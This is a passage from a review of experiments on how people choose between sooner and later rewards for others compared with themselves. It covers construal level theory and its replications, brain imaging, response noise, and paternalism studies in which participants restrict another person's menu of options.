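Lu and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends to other purchases. In their first study, 70 Chinese students rated how likely they were to buy practical and enjoyable versions of four products, either for themselves or for a friend they named. On a nine-point scale, the enjoyable versions averaged 4.71 when students were choosing for themselves and 5.69 for the friend. In a second study, with 75 students and 11 pairs of products, students were again more inclined to choose enjoyable products for a friend than for themselves. They also expected to feel less guilty when choosing these products for a friend, which Lu and colleagues believe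 explains the difference.

However, this evidence is weak as a replication for food. The only food in the first study was chocolate, which did not show the pattern. In the second study, students leaned more towards cake over fruit for a friend than for themselves, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. The clearest results came from products such as headsets, laptops and newspapers, which have little to do with delayed harm to health.

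Other food studies suggest the opposite. According to de Oliveira and Jacobson, an experiment by Lusk, Marette and Norwood found that people sometimes choose a healthier snack for others than for themselves. In *The child brain computes and utilizes internalized maternal choices*, children's own food choices depended on how tasty they found each item and not on how healthy they thought it was. When the same children predicted what their mothers would choose for them, health mattered more than taste. Mothers may be more indulgent than their children predict.

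In a similar-looking study, *I Eat Healthier Than You* (Sproesser, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015), sixty participants assembled healthy, typical and unhealthy meals from a buffet of 72 imitation foods, for themselves and for an average peer. Their own typical meal was much closer in calories to their healthy meal than to their unhealthy one. The peer's typical meal was a guess about what that person eats, not a choice made for them, so an unhealthy one would not mean that participants wanted the peer to eat badly.

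### How the task affects the direction

When a choice for a friend resembles a gift, people tend to choose more immediate pleasure than they would allow themselves. When they divide a chore between today and a later date for someone they know little about, they postpone slightly more of it than they would for themselves. In both cases they may be trying to please the recipient or spare him something unpleasant. Concern for the recipient can thus make people choose less patiently, as it seems to have done when Rau's altruists made choices about money.

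Caregiving may work differently. *A framework for understanding consumer choices for others* distinguishes caregiving from gifts, shared consumption and everyday favours. People who give gifts or do favours mainly follow the recipient's preferences, while caregivers weigh those preferences against their own. A mother may leave doughnuts out of her son's lunch even though he likes them, yet happily bring them to a friend. This distinction would reconcile Laran's results with the children's predictions, but Laran's supermarket shoppers also bought indulgent food for their families, so being responsible for someone does not guarantee restraint.

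Kölle and Wenner found a difference in the other direction when participants repeated their decisions on the day the work was due. Participants moved some of their own work to the later date but largely kept to the plans they had made for someone else. They were no more patient for others overall, and that day they assigned almost the same amount of immediate work to the other person as to themselves.

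## Psychological distance and weaker feelings as explanations

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why people choose differently for others than for themselves. The chooser may feel less desire for someone else's reward, picture the choice more abstractly, follow a social norm, or misjudge what the other person wants. Which explanations hold matters for AI delegates, because a system with no desire for its user's $30 can still be wrong about whether she wants it today.

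### Weaker desire for someone else's reward

An immediate reward arouses desire in the person who is about to receive it. According to the affect explanation ("affect" means feelings), this desire makes waiting hard, and someone choosing for another person feels little of it. *Follow the heart or the head?*, a review of research on emotion and reasoning, attributes self–other differences to people being more emotionally involved when something concerns themselves and more analytic when it concerns somebody distant.

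Weaker feelings make a person more patient only if they reduce the appeal of an immediate reward by a larger proportion than that of a later one. Suppose the woman with β = 0.6 cares a tenth as much about a stranger's money as about her own. If she still gives extra weight to immediate rewards, his $30 today is worth 3 to her and his $35 in four weeks is worth 2.1, so she takes the early payment for him, as she would for herself. If she gives no extra weight to immediate rewards when choosing for him, the two payments are worth 3 and 3.5 to her, and she waits.

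The self–other difference should therefore appear mainly when one of the options is immediate. If the difference were just as large when both payments were at least a year away, weaker desire could not be the cause. Shapiro's estimates from Ahmedabad were in the predicted direction but too imprecise to settle the question. Kölle and Wenner's experiment with work fits the prediction better, because participants postponed their own work once it was due immediately but largely kept to the plans they had made for someone else.

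Weaker desire should also help most where temptation is strongest. Mahy and colleagues (2020) studied how long children could wait for a treat, either for themselves or for another person. They suggest that taking someone else's perspective may help younger children, who find waiting hardest, but not older ones. The evidence is thin, because this difference between ages was only marginally significant in their experiment with 132 children aged three to seven.

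People's feelings about a reward can weaken even when the reward is their own. In self-distancing, people step back from their own experience, for instance by thinking about themselves as an outsider would. *Discounting from a distance* (2021), by Josie Chen and Tai-Sen He, applied this idea to language by examining what happens when people leave out personal pronouns such as "I". Leaving out the pronoun made choices more patient, as choosing for somebody else does in some experiments. A wrong guess about another person cannot explain this shift, because people were choosing for themselves.

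If people are more patient for others because they don't feel the other person's desire, imagining that person's feelings should make them less patient. O'Connell and colleagues (2013), in *The role of empathy in choosing rewards from another's perspective*, told participants to imagine themselves in the recipient's position. Participants then discounted delayed rewards more steeply for others than for themselves, and most steeply for people who were socially distant. Feeling the recipient's desire could explain why participants were no longer more patient for others, but not why they were less patient for others than for themselves. Highly empathic participants also discounted less steeply for distant people than participants with little empathy did, although the explanation predicts the opposite, since they should have felt a distant person's temptation more strongly.

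### Picturing a distant choice abstractly

Construal level theory explains the difference by how people think rather than how they feel. It holds that people picture near things concretely, by their practical details, and remote things abstractly, by their purpose and main features. The construal level is how abstractly a person pictures something, and psychological distance is how remote it is in time, space, social relationship or likelihood. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman (2003) suggest that the habit comes from experience. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so they get used to thinking about distant events in outline and keep doing so even when they know the details.

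According to the theory, the chooser pictures a stranger's payment in outline because he is socially distant from her. The amount is the main feature of a payment and the delay is a detail, so the extra $5 counts for more than it would if she were choosing for herself, and the four weeks count for less. She therefore chooses the $35 for him. This explanation fails if people do not think more abstractly about distant others, or if they give the amount no more weight when choosing for others. The theory also implies that all kinds of distance should have similar effects, so people should also choose more patiently when payments are unlikely.

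*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Intertemporal Choice and Risky Choice* (Chen Haixian and He Guibing, 2014) supports this. People chose between 50 yuan immediately and 90 yuan in three months as a reward for taking part in a later experiment. Only 24% chose the 90 yuan for themselves, while 43% chose it for someone else, though some of the rise could be due to people choosing more randomly for others. People also chose the 90 yuan more often when the experiment was six months away instead of imminent, and when they had a 10% chance of taking part instead of 90%.

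Li and Chu (2024), in *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing*, tested the same three kinds of distance in separate experiments with 75 to 80 students each, and tracked the students' eye movements. Each student made 16 choices between lottery prizes, such as 450 yuan immediately or 600 yuan a month later. Students chose the smaller, sooner prize 78% of the time when the lottery was the same day and 53% of the time when it was 30 days away. They chose it 69% of the time for themselves and 55% of the time for a stranger. The chance of receiving the prize hardly affected their choices: they chose the smaller, sooner prize 63% of the time when the chance was 90% and 61% of the time when it was 10%.

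Li and Chu had asked 114 other people how distant each situation felt. A 10% chance felt about as distant as a stranger's prize or a lottery in 30 days, so a feeling of closeness does not explain why the students ignored the low probability. Li and Chu suggest that uncertainty made the students want the money early, which cancelled out the effect of thinking abstractly. They did not measure these two effects separately, and there is a simpler explanation. A 10% chance reduces the value of both prizes in the same proportion, so someone who multiplies value by probability has no reason to change her choice. On that view, Chen and He's result for probability is the one that needs explaining.

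Their results for time do not favour construal level theory either. Present bias predicts them just as well, because moving the lottery 30 days away puts both prizes in the future. The students also gave up little by being patient, since those who chose delayed prizes received their actual payment without delay.

The eye movements allow a more direct test, because people should look at the amount more if it matters more at a distance. Students looked at the amounts somewhat more than at the delays, but no more so when choosing for a stranger than for themselves. The order in which they looked did change. Students choosing for themselves tended to look at one whole option before the other, while those choosing for a stranger tended to compare amount with amount and delay with delay. Li and Chu suggest that people simplify distant choices to save effort, which is a different mechanism from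 giving the amount more weight.

Studies of spatial distance also conflict. Li and Chu cite work by Maglio, Trope and Liberman in which people chose larger, later rewards more often when the setting was far away. But He, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Sense of control matters* that people preferred short-term returns when an investment project was far away, apparently because they felt less in control of it.

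### Moving a reward closer or further away

In *Similar psychological distance reduces temporal discounting*, Kim, Schnall and White (2013) propose a different version of the construal explanation. They argue that people choose badly between a present and a future reward because they picture the present one concretely and the future one abstractly, and that people wait more readily when they picture both the same way.

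Researchers can reduce discounting by making the future feel closer or the present feel more distant. In three of Kim, Schnall and White's five studies, participants considered future trips to Paris, and they discounted less when they thought about the later trip in relatively concrete terms. In the other two, the researchers made only the present sums of money feel more distant, by changing how socially close the person involved was, and this also reduced discounting.

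The Paris studies are a problem for the simple idea that abstract thinking produces patience, because in those studies a more concrete picture made people more patient. But both halves of the result also fit an explanation based on feelings. A vivid picture of Paris could increase desire for the later trip, and linking present money to a more distant person could reduce desire for the money. The first possibility resembles an older idea, that people undervalue later rewards because they have trouble feeling what their future selves will feel. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* calls this the empathy-gap model.

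To separate thoughts from feelings, a researcher could test whether distance makes the larger reward more attractive or the tempting one less attractive. *Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* reports such a test for gambling, in which participants compared a bet with a high chance of a small prize and a bet with a low chance of a large one. Delay weakened participants' positive feelings about the safer bet. It did not make the large prize more attractive, which it should have done if it made people focus on the size of the prize. These experiments concern risk and not patience, but a similar test with $30 and $35 would show whether the $30 loses its appeal when it belongs to a stranger.

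### Attempts to replicate construal level theory

Large replications have since cast doubt on the theory's first step, that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each everyday action. For "locking a door", the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house".

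Two of the four experiments repeated well-known earlier ones. In the original experiment on time, 32 participants imagined doing the actions either tomorrow or next year, and the groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. Calderon and colleagues found a difference of 0.08. Their participants who imagined next year chose the abstract description for an average of 9.4 of the 19 actions, compared with 9.1 for those who imagined tomorrow. The effect of distance in space fell from 0.55 in the original experiment to 0.04 in the repeat, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03 in a new experiment. Neither of these last two effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

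The experiment on social distance matters most for proxy choice. Some participants imagined a person of their own sex and about their own age, with a similar education and shared interests, and others imagined someone who differed in all these respects. The theory predicts abstract descriptions to be more common for the dissimilar person, but they were less common, with a difference of 0.27. This result came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Abstract descriptions generally sound more flattering, and participants described similar people more flatteringly. After Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the difference was 0.006.

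A weak test is an unlikely explanation for these results. Participants felt the intended distance, and the researchers had left out experiments that others had failed to replicate, so their selection favoured the theory. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project presented at a conference of the research-reform society SIPS, repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate.

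In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined the published studies and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. Calderon and colleagues report that when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2024 and corrected for selective publication, the estimate was close to zero. The typical earlier experiment had only about 70 participants, far too few to detect an effect of 0.08.

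Part of the theory may still be right. The questionnaire measures only one kind of abstraction, whether people think about why or how someone does something. The social experiment compared two imaginary people, so it did not test whether people think more abstractly about others than about themselves. There is also some separate evidence that abstraction affects patience. In *The Effect of Construal Level* (2011), Chen Haixian and He Guibing put people into an abstract or concrete frame of mind, and this changed how they chose between sooner and later outcomes. But that result can help explain why people choose more patiently for a stranger only if deciding about a stranger's payment makes them think more abstractly.

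### Social norms and wrong guesses

A chooser may do what she thinks people generally approve of, and many people consider it sensible to wait for a larger sum. When the woman chooses for herself, this standard competes with her desire for the $30. It has more influence when she chooses for a stranger, because she feels less desire and may expect to have to justify her decision. The norm explanation therefore relies partly on weaker feelings. Unlike the affect explanation, it allows the self–other difference to change direction with the situation, because people may approve of prudence with money and generosity with gifts.

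If people agreed that a stranger should wait but then chose the early payment for him, that would be evidence against this explanation. Ziegler and Tunney asked only for opinions, and different people made the choices in the experiments with real payments. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to ask the same people for both their opinions and their choices.

The misprediction explanation assumes instead that the chooser tries to pick what the other person would pick, but predicts it wrongly. A mother who overestimates her son's impatience will take the $30 for him when he would have waited, and one who underestimates it will make him wait against his wishes. The direction of the self–other difference should therefore depend on the chooser's beliefs about the other person's patience, and accurate information should remove the difference.

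De Oliveira and Jacobson came closest to testing whether wrong guesses explain the difference when they showed students recipients' ratings of their own patience. If wrong guesses were the whole cause, students should have chosen differently for recipients who called themselves patient than for those who called themselves impatient, but they did not. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because a rating on a five-point scale is little help in guessing when someone would prefer to copy passages about highways.

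Wrong guesses about what others want could also explain O'Connell and colleagues' results. When participants tried to imagine what a distant person would want, they may have imagined someone more impatient than themselves, as Białaszek and colleagues' students did when they imagined a fellow student's advice.

### Friends, strangers, chores and treats

None of the four explanations covers all the results. Weaker desire best explains why people keep to plans they made for others, while beliefs about the recipient and norms better explain why the self–other difference reverses. Construal level theory is the weakest explanation, because its first step has largely failed to replicate and it does not predict the reversals.

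Choices about money for close friends do little to separate the explanations. People usually choose for a friend much as they choose for themselves. We would expect this if they feel some of the friend's temptation, picture the friend's life in detail, or know what the friend wants. This pattern fits the norm explanation less well, since a general approval of patience should apply to friends as much as to strangers.

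Choices for strangers test these explanations better. If people felt little desire for a stranger's reward, or thought mainly about its size, they should be more patient for strangers than for themselves. Participants were more patient for strangers in studies by Chen and He and by Li and Chu, but Wang and colleagues' students took the immediate payment more often for a stranger than for themselves. Misprediction allows for both results, because people can be wrong about strangers in either direction, but it predicts which result will occur only if researchers measure what choosers believe. The caution that Vlaev and colleagues propose explains only the impatient choices.

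People don't dread someone else's boredom, so the weaker-feelings explanation predicts that they will give others more work today than they would give themselves. De Oliveira and Jacobson's students did the opposite. But the explanation does fit Kölle and Wenner's results. Both findings make sense if the chooser's beliefs about the other person shape the original plan, and the chooser's feelings determine whether they abandon it when the day comes.

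In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with free time, students chose the shorter, earlier break for a friend. Construal level theory can explain this only if study counts as the main feature of the situation and the break as a detail. With money, the larger reward counts as the main feature, so the theory predicts the later option. Without a rule for deciding in advance which feature is the main one, the theory can fit either result.

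The affect explanation can accommodate people choosing treats for friends. Feeling less temptation should make celery easier to choose, but choosing a doughnut also involves guilt, and Lu and colleagues' students expected to feel less of that too when buying for a friend. If both feelings weaken, the result depends on which weakens more, so the affect explanation can't predict the choice until someone has measured both. A norm of generosity explains the doughnuts more directly. It also fits Laran's finding that a reminder about health made people's choices for others more balanced, since such a reminder could change what seems appropriate to give a friend.

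## Brain imaging, eye tracking and the problem of random choices

If a stranger's $30 tempts people less than their own, their brains should respond to it less. Researchers have looked for this difference with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Others have recorded eye movements, and their results raise the possibility that people choose carelessly for strangers, which can look like patience.

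### Immediate rewards in the brain scanner

Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011), in *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, scanned people while they made 80 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, 40 for themselves and 40 for a stranger. The sooner payment averaged about €20. The later payment was 1% to 50% larger and came two or four weeks after the sooner one. In 16 of each set of 40 choices, the sooner payment was available that day, and in the other 24 both payments were at least two weeks away.

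When participants chose for themselves, an immediate payment increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, and in two areas near the front of the brain's midline. It made no detectable difference in these regions when they chose for the other person. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that people are less emotionally engaged when they choose for someone else, or for themselves between two future payments.

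This is the most direct evidence that people feel less desire for another person's reward, but it depends on inferring a feeling from the location of brain activity. The ventral striatum also responds to the size and likelihood of a reward, so activity there doesn't necessarily indicate temptation.

The choices are harder to interpret. Albrecht and colleagues report more patience for others, but de Oliveira describes their evidence as mixed. Participants who discounted strongly chose the later payment 39% of the time for themselves and 47% of the time for the other person. Moderate discounters chose it slightly less often for the other person (63%) than for themselves (67%).

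Both groups moved towards 50%. If the researchers grouped participants by the same choices for themselves that served as the baseline, some of this movement would have occurred whoever the recipient was. A person who happens to take the early payment unusually often in one set of choices will probably look more patient in the next.

Participants also showed present bias when they chose for the other person, although the scans showed no response in the reward regions to that person's immediate payments. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that activity in those regions causes present bias. Either present bias for others has a different source, or the regions responded too weakly for the scanner to detect.

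### Watching somebody else choose

In a second experiment, Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2013), in *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It*, scanned the brains of 30 people as they watched a "decision maker" choose for them and for a stranger. The observers did not know that the decision maker was working with the researchers, who had set the choices to match how often participants in the first experiment had picked each option. Each observer received the money from one of the choices made for them.

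The ventral striatum and several areas along the brain's midline were again more active when the observer might receive money that day, although she had no say in the choice. An immediate payment for the stranger did not have this effect. The response to an immediate reward therefore does not depend on making the choice, and a woman who lets someone else decide about her $30 may still want it today.

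Less attention to the stranger's payments could have produced the same difference. To check, the researchers occasionally had observers press a button themselves. Observers responded about equally fast whether the surrounding choices were for them or for the stranger, which makes inattention an unlikely explanation. This is weaker evidence against inattention in the first experiment, where participants had to work out what to choose for a stranger.

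Three other regions, including the precuneus at the back of the brain, responded to immediate payments regardless of who received them. This activity might help explain the present bias in choices for others in the first experiment, but Albrecht and colleagues had not predicted the result and call their interpretation speculative.

### The future self as another person

Albrecht and colleagues connect their first experiment to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's future selves may be more like other people than like her present self. Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, take this idea literally and propose that the brain treats a person's future selves as separate people, so that a decision about time is a strategic interaction between several agents. As evidence, they cite studies in which imagining one's own future involved brain systems similar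 to those used for thinking about other people's minds.

Brain stimulation provides a stronger test, because researchers can disrupt a region and see what changes. In 2016 Alexander Soutschek, Christian Ruff and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain that helps people take another person's perspective. According to the University of Zurich's *Overcoming egocentricity increases self-control*, participants then chose immediate payments more often, shared less money and became worse at taking another person's perspective. *Thinking about others and the future* adds that the participants who had the most trouble setting aside their own viewpoint tended to prefer immediate rewards.

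Soutschek suggests that this region "may represent the own future self like another person". On this view, waiting for her $35 is, for the woman, similar to giving money to someone else.

Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues (2020), in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification*, repeated the test with 60 participants. Half received 40 seconds of stimulation over the temporoparietal junction on the right side, and half received it over the top of the head as a comparison. Before and after, they chose between 10 Swiss francs that day and 10 to 20 francs after a delay of one to 180 days. The researchers described these choices with an extended version of the formula that Ziegler and Tunney used:

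V = A / (1 + kD)^s

The added number, s, mainly affects how steeply a person discounts long delays. Disrupting the temporoparietal junction increased s but did not reliably change k, so participants became less patient mostly about distant payments. This modest result reached significance at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction, and it did not appear when the researchers used the β-δ model or the original formula. However, two earlier experiments had also found steeper discounting of long delays.

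Participants also judged whether events such as their wedding were in the past or the future. Compared with the other group, those whose temporoparietal junction had been disrupted became slower at judging future events relative to past ones. Participants who slowed down more also tended to become more impatient about long delays, though the correlation was only 0.17. Soutschek and colleagues conclude that the region helps people be patient by directing their attention to the future. This differs from the usual account of self-control, in which a person suppresses a desire for something available now.

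A stranger has a present and a future too, so taking his perspective need not make people more patient for him than for themselves. They might imagine how much he wants the $30 today or how pleased he will be with the $35 in four weeks. O'Connell and colleagues' participants became less patient for others when they put themselves in the recipient's position. In the stimulation experiments, participants chose between their own money now and later, or between their own money and somebody else's, but did not choose when a stranger should be paid. Soutschek and Mattes, in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, also note that researchers disagree about which aspects of social behaviour the region controls.

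Disrupting a brain region might simply make people choose more erratically, which could explain Soutschek and colleagues' result, but they found no significant increase in randomness after the stimulation. Experiments on choosing for others need the same check, and the results there are less reassuring.

### Patient choices or careless ones?

A preregistered experiment published in the *Journal of Pacific Rim Psychology* in 2026 recorded the eye movements of 100 students. Each made 80 choices for themselves and 80 for a stranger. They chose the later payment 28.2% of the time for themselves and 37.4% of the time for the stranger, which looks like greater patience on the stranger's behalf.

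The students also seem to have taken less care when choosing for a stranger. They spent less time looking at the information about the options and examined it in a less orderly way. The share of choices that did not fit a student's other choices rose from 16.4% to 19.2%. The study concludes that response noise produced the apparent patience.

Response noise is inconsistency in a person's choices, and it moves the share of choices for each option towards 50%. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice will pick the later payment half the time, however patient she is. The students picked it much less than half the time for themselves, so any random choices they made for the stranger would have made them look more patient.

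If this explanation is right, the experiment provides no evidence about weaker temptation or abstract thinking, and no reason to expect an AI delegate to choose patiently unless it is careless in the same way.

The students looked for less time and in a less orderly way, but they did not necessarily choose at random. A student who decided that strangers should usually get the bigger payment could choose quickly, without comparing every detail, and still make systematically patient choices. The eye movements are consistent with both explanations, so telling them apart requires data on what the students chose.

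### How much guessing would it take?

If students had the same preferences in both roles but sometimes guessed when choosing for the stranger, each guess would replace a 28.2% chance of picking the later payment with a 50% chance, an increase of 21.8 percentage points. To produce the observed increase of 9.2 points, they would have to guess on about 42% (9.2/21.8) of their choices for the stranger.

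That much guessing should have raised the share of inconsistent choices from 16.4% to about 31%, because half of all guesses go against the student's real preference. The actual share rose only to 19.2%, which corresponds to guessing on about 8% of choices. Guessing at that rate would raise the share of later choices by less than 2 points.

The explanation has a similar problem even if the noise is not pure guessing. Out of 80 choices, the average student picked the later payment about seven more times for the stranger than for herself. If her preferences had not changed, those extra later choices must be mistakes, along with any mistakes in the other direction. Yet she made only about two more inconsistent choices for the stranger.

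The count may have left out some mistakes. Researchers usually identify inconsistent choices by finding the discount rate that best fits a person's answers and counting the answers that contradict it. If they fit a new rate to the choices for the stranger, some errors will be consistent with that rate and won't be counted. For example, a student might wait four weeks for her own money only if $30 became at least $45, but carelessly accept the later payment at $42, $43 and $44 as well when choosing for the stranger. A newly fitted rate would put her switching point at $42, so none of these mistakes would be counted.

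For noise to explain the whole difference, refitting would have to hide about five mistakes per student. This is possible, but only if the mistakes fall on particular options. Careless errors near the switching point tend to cancel out in the total, because a student who wrongly accepts $44 for the stranger is about as likely to wrongly reject $46. Errors far from the switching point can raise the total more easily, because an impatient student would normally reject many more options than she would accept. But a new discount rate does not hide those errors well, because no single switching point fits a student who waits for $32 on one occasion and refuses to wait for $50 on another.

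Noise therefore probably contributed to the increase, but the reported figures do not show that it caused all of it.

### The same pull in other experiments

If noise explains the difference between choices for oneself and for others, the results should vary with the options on offer. People should look more patient for others if they mostly take the early payment for themselves, and less patient if they mostly wait. The table below shows the same calculation for other experiments that reported how often people chose the later payment.

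| Experiment | Later payment for oneself | Later payment for another | Guessing needed to explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and He | 24% | 43% | 73% of choices |
| 2026 eye-tracking experiment | 28% | 37% | 42% |
| Li and Chu | 31% | 45% | 74% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, strong discounters | 39% | 47% | 73% |
| Wang and colleagues, stranger | 53% | 47% | Guessing alone cannot explain it |
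| Albrecht and colleagues, moderate discounters | 67% | 63% | 24% |
| Vlaev and colleagues | 80% | 75% | 17% |

Every change except the one Wang and colleagues found is towards 50%. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from the sums and delays researchers offered rather than from differences in how people feel about strangers. Wang and colleagues' students crossed 50%, which guessing cannot explain, though the change was small.

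The last column suggests that noise probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because it is hard to believe that people chose at random nearly three quarters of the time in several experiments. Part of the changes could come from a real difference in patience or, in the study by Albrecht and colleagues, from how the participants were sorted.

### Carelessness and uncertainty

People can choose inconsistently without being careless. Someone who has no idea whether a stranger needs money today may sincerely prefer the early payment at one moment and the later one at the next. Cavagnaro, Yang and Regenwetter (2024), in *Choose for others as you would choose for yourself*, tried to separate such changes in preference from mistakes.

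Researchers asked 20 participants to choose between lotteries for themselves, a close friend and a stranger. Some lotteries offered a better chance of winning and others a larger prize. Participants faced each choice six times, spread among hundreds of others, so that the researchers could measure how often they contradicted themselves. Two of each participant's choices were played out for real gift cards. For each person and recipient, the researchers then compared two explanations for the contradictions. One was that the person had a fixed ranking of the lotteries and sometimes chose against it by mistake. The other was that the ranking itself changed from one occasion to the next.

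A model with changing preferences fitted nine of the 20 participants better than one with fixed preferences when they chose for a stranger, but only four when they chose for themselves and four when they chose for a friend. Among people with fixed preferences, the amount of error seemed to vary more between people than between recipients. This suggests that people are unsure what strangers want more than it suggests that they stop paying attention. The result is consistent with the uncertainty that Vlaev and colleagues propose, although the sample was small and the choices were about risk.

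Cavagnaro and colleagues also included choices about time. The delays were so short that participants almost always chose the larger payment, whoever received it, so the researchers set these results aside. The results are still evidence about how often people choose at random. If participants had guessed on 42% of their choices for the stranger, they would have picked the smaller payment about a fifth of the time. So people do not guess that often for strangers when the answer is obvious, though they may still choose erratically when the two options are close.

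### How to separate noise from patience

The 2026 experiment could not separate noise from patience, because either one would make participants choose the later payment more often for the stranger. A better test would add choices in which most people already wait for the larger payment. Suppose that 80% of participants choose $60 in four weeks over $30 today for themselves. If they guess on 42% of their choices for a stranger, the share who wait will fall to about 67%. If they are more patient for the stranger, it will rise above 80%.

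A fall in waiting would not prove that the cause was noise, since people might also take the early payment for a stranger out of caution. Participants should therefore face some options where most people take the early payment for themselves and others where most people wait. Noise should increase waiting in the first kind and reduce it in the second. Greater patience for the stranger should increase waiting in both, and caution should reduce it in both. Researchers could then tell these causes apart, though if several operate at once, they would still need to estimate how much each contributes.

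If 98% of participants already wait when choosing for themselves, the experiment can hardly detect greater patience for others, so the larger, later payment must not be too attractive. People also differ in what they consider worth waiting for, so the researchers should adjust the sums to each participant, using a separate set of choices made beforehand. If they used choices from the experiment itself, they would select options on which a participant happened to be unusually patient or impatient, and her later answers would move back towards her average whoever the recipient was.

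Participants should also make each choice several times, as they did in Cavagnaro and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could then count contradictions directly, without first estimating a discount rate that might hide some of them.

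## Experiments in which people remove others' impatient options

In most of the experiments so far, the chooser had to pick something for the other person, even if they had no opinion. Other researchers have asked participants to decide which options another person may choose from. A participant with no opinion can leave every option in place, and one who removes options at random should remove patient and impatient ones equally often. These experiments study paternalism, which means restricting or steering people for what one believes is their own good.

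### Building someone else's menu

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 participants in Cologne act as "choice architects", who set the options for a later participant, the recipient. One of their menus was:

- nothing today and €15 in six months
- €2 today and €12 in six months
- €4 today and €2 in six months

More money today always meant less money overall. The architect chose which options to make available and had to leave at least one. These choices did not affect her pay.

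The recipient ranked all three options without knowing which ones were available, and received the highest-ranked option that the architect had left. The architect knew this. Removing an option could therefore change only how much money the recipient received and when, and could not spare him effort or a struggle with temptation.

Architects could also give advice by writing a message or by marking an option with a red asterisk to show the recipient that an earlier participant advised against it. Otherwise, an architect might have removed an option only because she had no other way to express her opinion.

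Across four such menus, architects removed the least patient option in 32.7% of cases, the middle option in 11.6%, and the most patient option in 5.1%. The more money an option would cost the recipient, the more often they removed it. Advice followed the same pattern, and the few architects who wrote messages mostly praised patience. When architects removed something, they considered the smaller menu better for the recipient in 65% of cases and worse in 26%.

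Some architects may have removed options just to have something to do. To test this, Ambuehl and colleagues replaced the payments in six months with tokens that the recipient could exchange for cash the same day, at a rate only he knew. Architects now had no impatience to disapprove of, but they still removed at least one option from 22.6% of menus, compared with 39.8% in the main experiment. Restlessness, carelessness or a sense of fairness could therefore explain a good share of all removals. But these motives don't explain why architects mainly removed impatient options. With tokens, they removed the counterpart of the least patient option 12.9% of the time and that of the most patient option 7.8% of the time, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment.

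### Why the restrictions do not correct present bias

An architect could justify a restriction by saying that the recipient is present-biased and would choose the €15 if deciding in advance. This is true of the woman with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. To her, €15 in six months is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, while €2 today and €12 in six months are worth 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.2, so she takes the middle option. If every payment comes a week later, β applies to all of them. The €15 is still worth 9, but the middle option is worth only 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so she chooses the €15 even when the middle option is available. An architect who wants to protect her from present bias therefore has a reason to remove the middle option when the €2 would be paid today, but not when it would be paid in a week.

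Ambuehl and colleagues ran this test by delaying all payments by a week in one of two similar menus. The delay made the architects more patient. They chose €0.31 less at the earlier date for themselves and expected recipients to choose €0.23 less. But they did not relax their restrictions. The largest early payment they allowed was €0.10 lower with the delay, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and they were somewhat more likely to consider their restrictions helpful.

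When no reward is immediate, restricting someone's options cannot correct present bias. The architects seem to have disapproved of accepting less money to get it sooner, whether or not the earlier payment was immediate. Overlooking the delay does not seem to explain the results, which were much the same among the 60% who correctly answered a later question about it.

Present bias of ordinary strength would lead almost nobody to choose the option the architects removed most often, €4 today and €2 later. A recipient would prefer it to the middle option only if they valued money in six months at less than a fifth of the same amount today. One architect defended the restrictions on these grounds: "A discount factor of 1/5 is very extreme."

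Ambuehl and colleagues asked the architects why someone might take €4 today over €10 in six months. The architects found it most plausible that the person urgently needed money for things like food or rent, or was generally impatient. They thought it very unlikely that someone who meant to wait would take the €4 by accident.

### Projecting mistakes or ideals

An architect who knows little about the recipient may draw on her own experience in two ways. If she tends to take early money and regrets it afterwards, she may assume that others share this weakness and remove the options she wishes she could resist. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism. If she instead waits for the €15 and thinks this is the right way to choose, she may remove the impatient options because she assumes that others share this ideal, or ought to. This is ideals-projective paternalism.

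The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about which architects will impose the most patience on others. If architects project their mistakes, it should be the least patient, because they have the most to regret. If they project their ideals, it should be the most patient. Both predictions assume that people who choose patiently for themselves generally have more patient ideals and make fewer mistakes by their own standards. If architects relied only on accurate knowledge of the population, their own patience would not affect the restrictions they imposed.

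Three to six days before the laboratory session, the architects had made choices about their own money online. These choices looked quite different from the later menus, so architects could not easily copy their earlier answers. Among those who removed any options, the most patient set a limit on the early payment about €1 lower than the least patient did, out of a possible difference of €5. When architects had to pick a single option for the recipient, the difference grew to about €1.60. Both results favour the ideals hypothesis.

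Choice architects' opinions on public policy mostly fit the same pattern. Ambuehl and colleagues asked the architects, who lived in Germany, about taxes in Switzerland that they would not have to pay. Frequent binge drinkers were less likely to support a higher alcohol tax, and smokers a higher tobacco tax. If smokers had projected their own regrets onto the Swiss, they should have been more supportive. In a separate survey of 161 Americans, the pattern held for alcohol taxes and compulsory retirement saving but not for taxes on sugary drinks or limits on high-interest loans, and none of the four policies showed the opposite pattern.

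Architects took recipients' wishes into account. In one part of the experiment, they allowed €0.31 less early money to recipients who described themselves as impatient and often regretting it than to those who described themselves as impatient and happy that way. But architects still applied their own ideals, because the architects' own patience affected their restrictions about equally whichever description they read.

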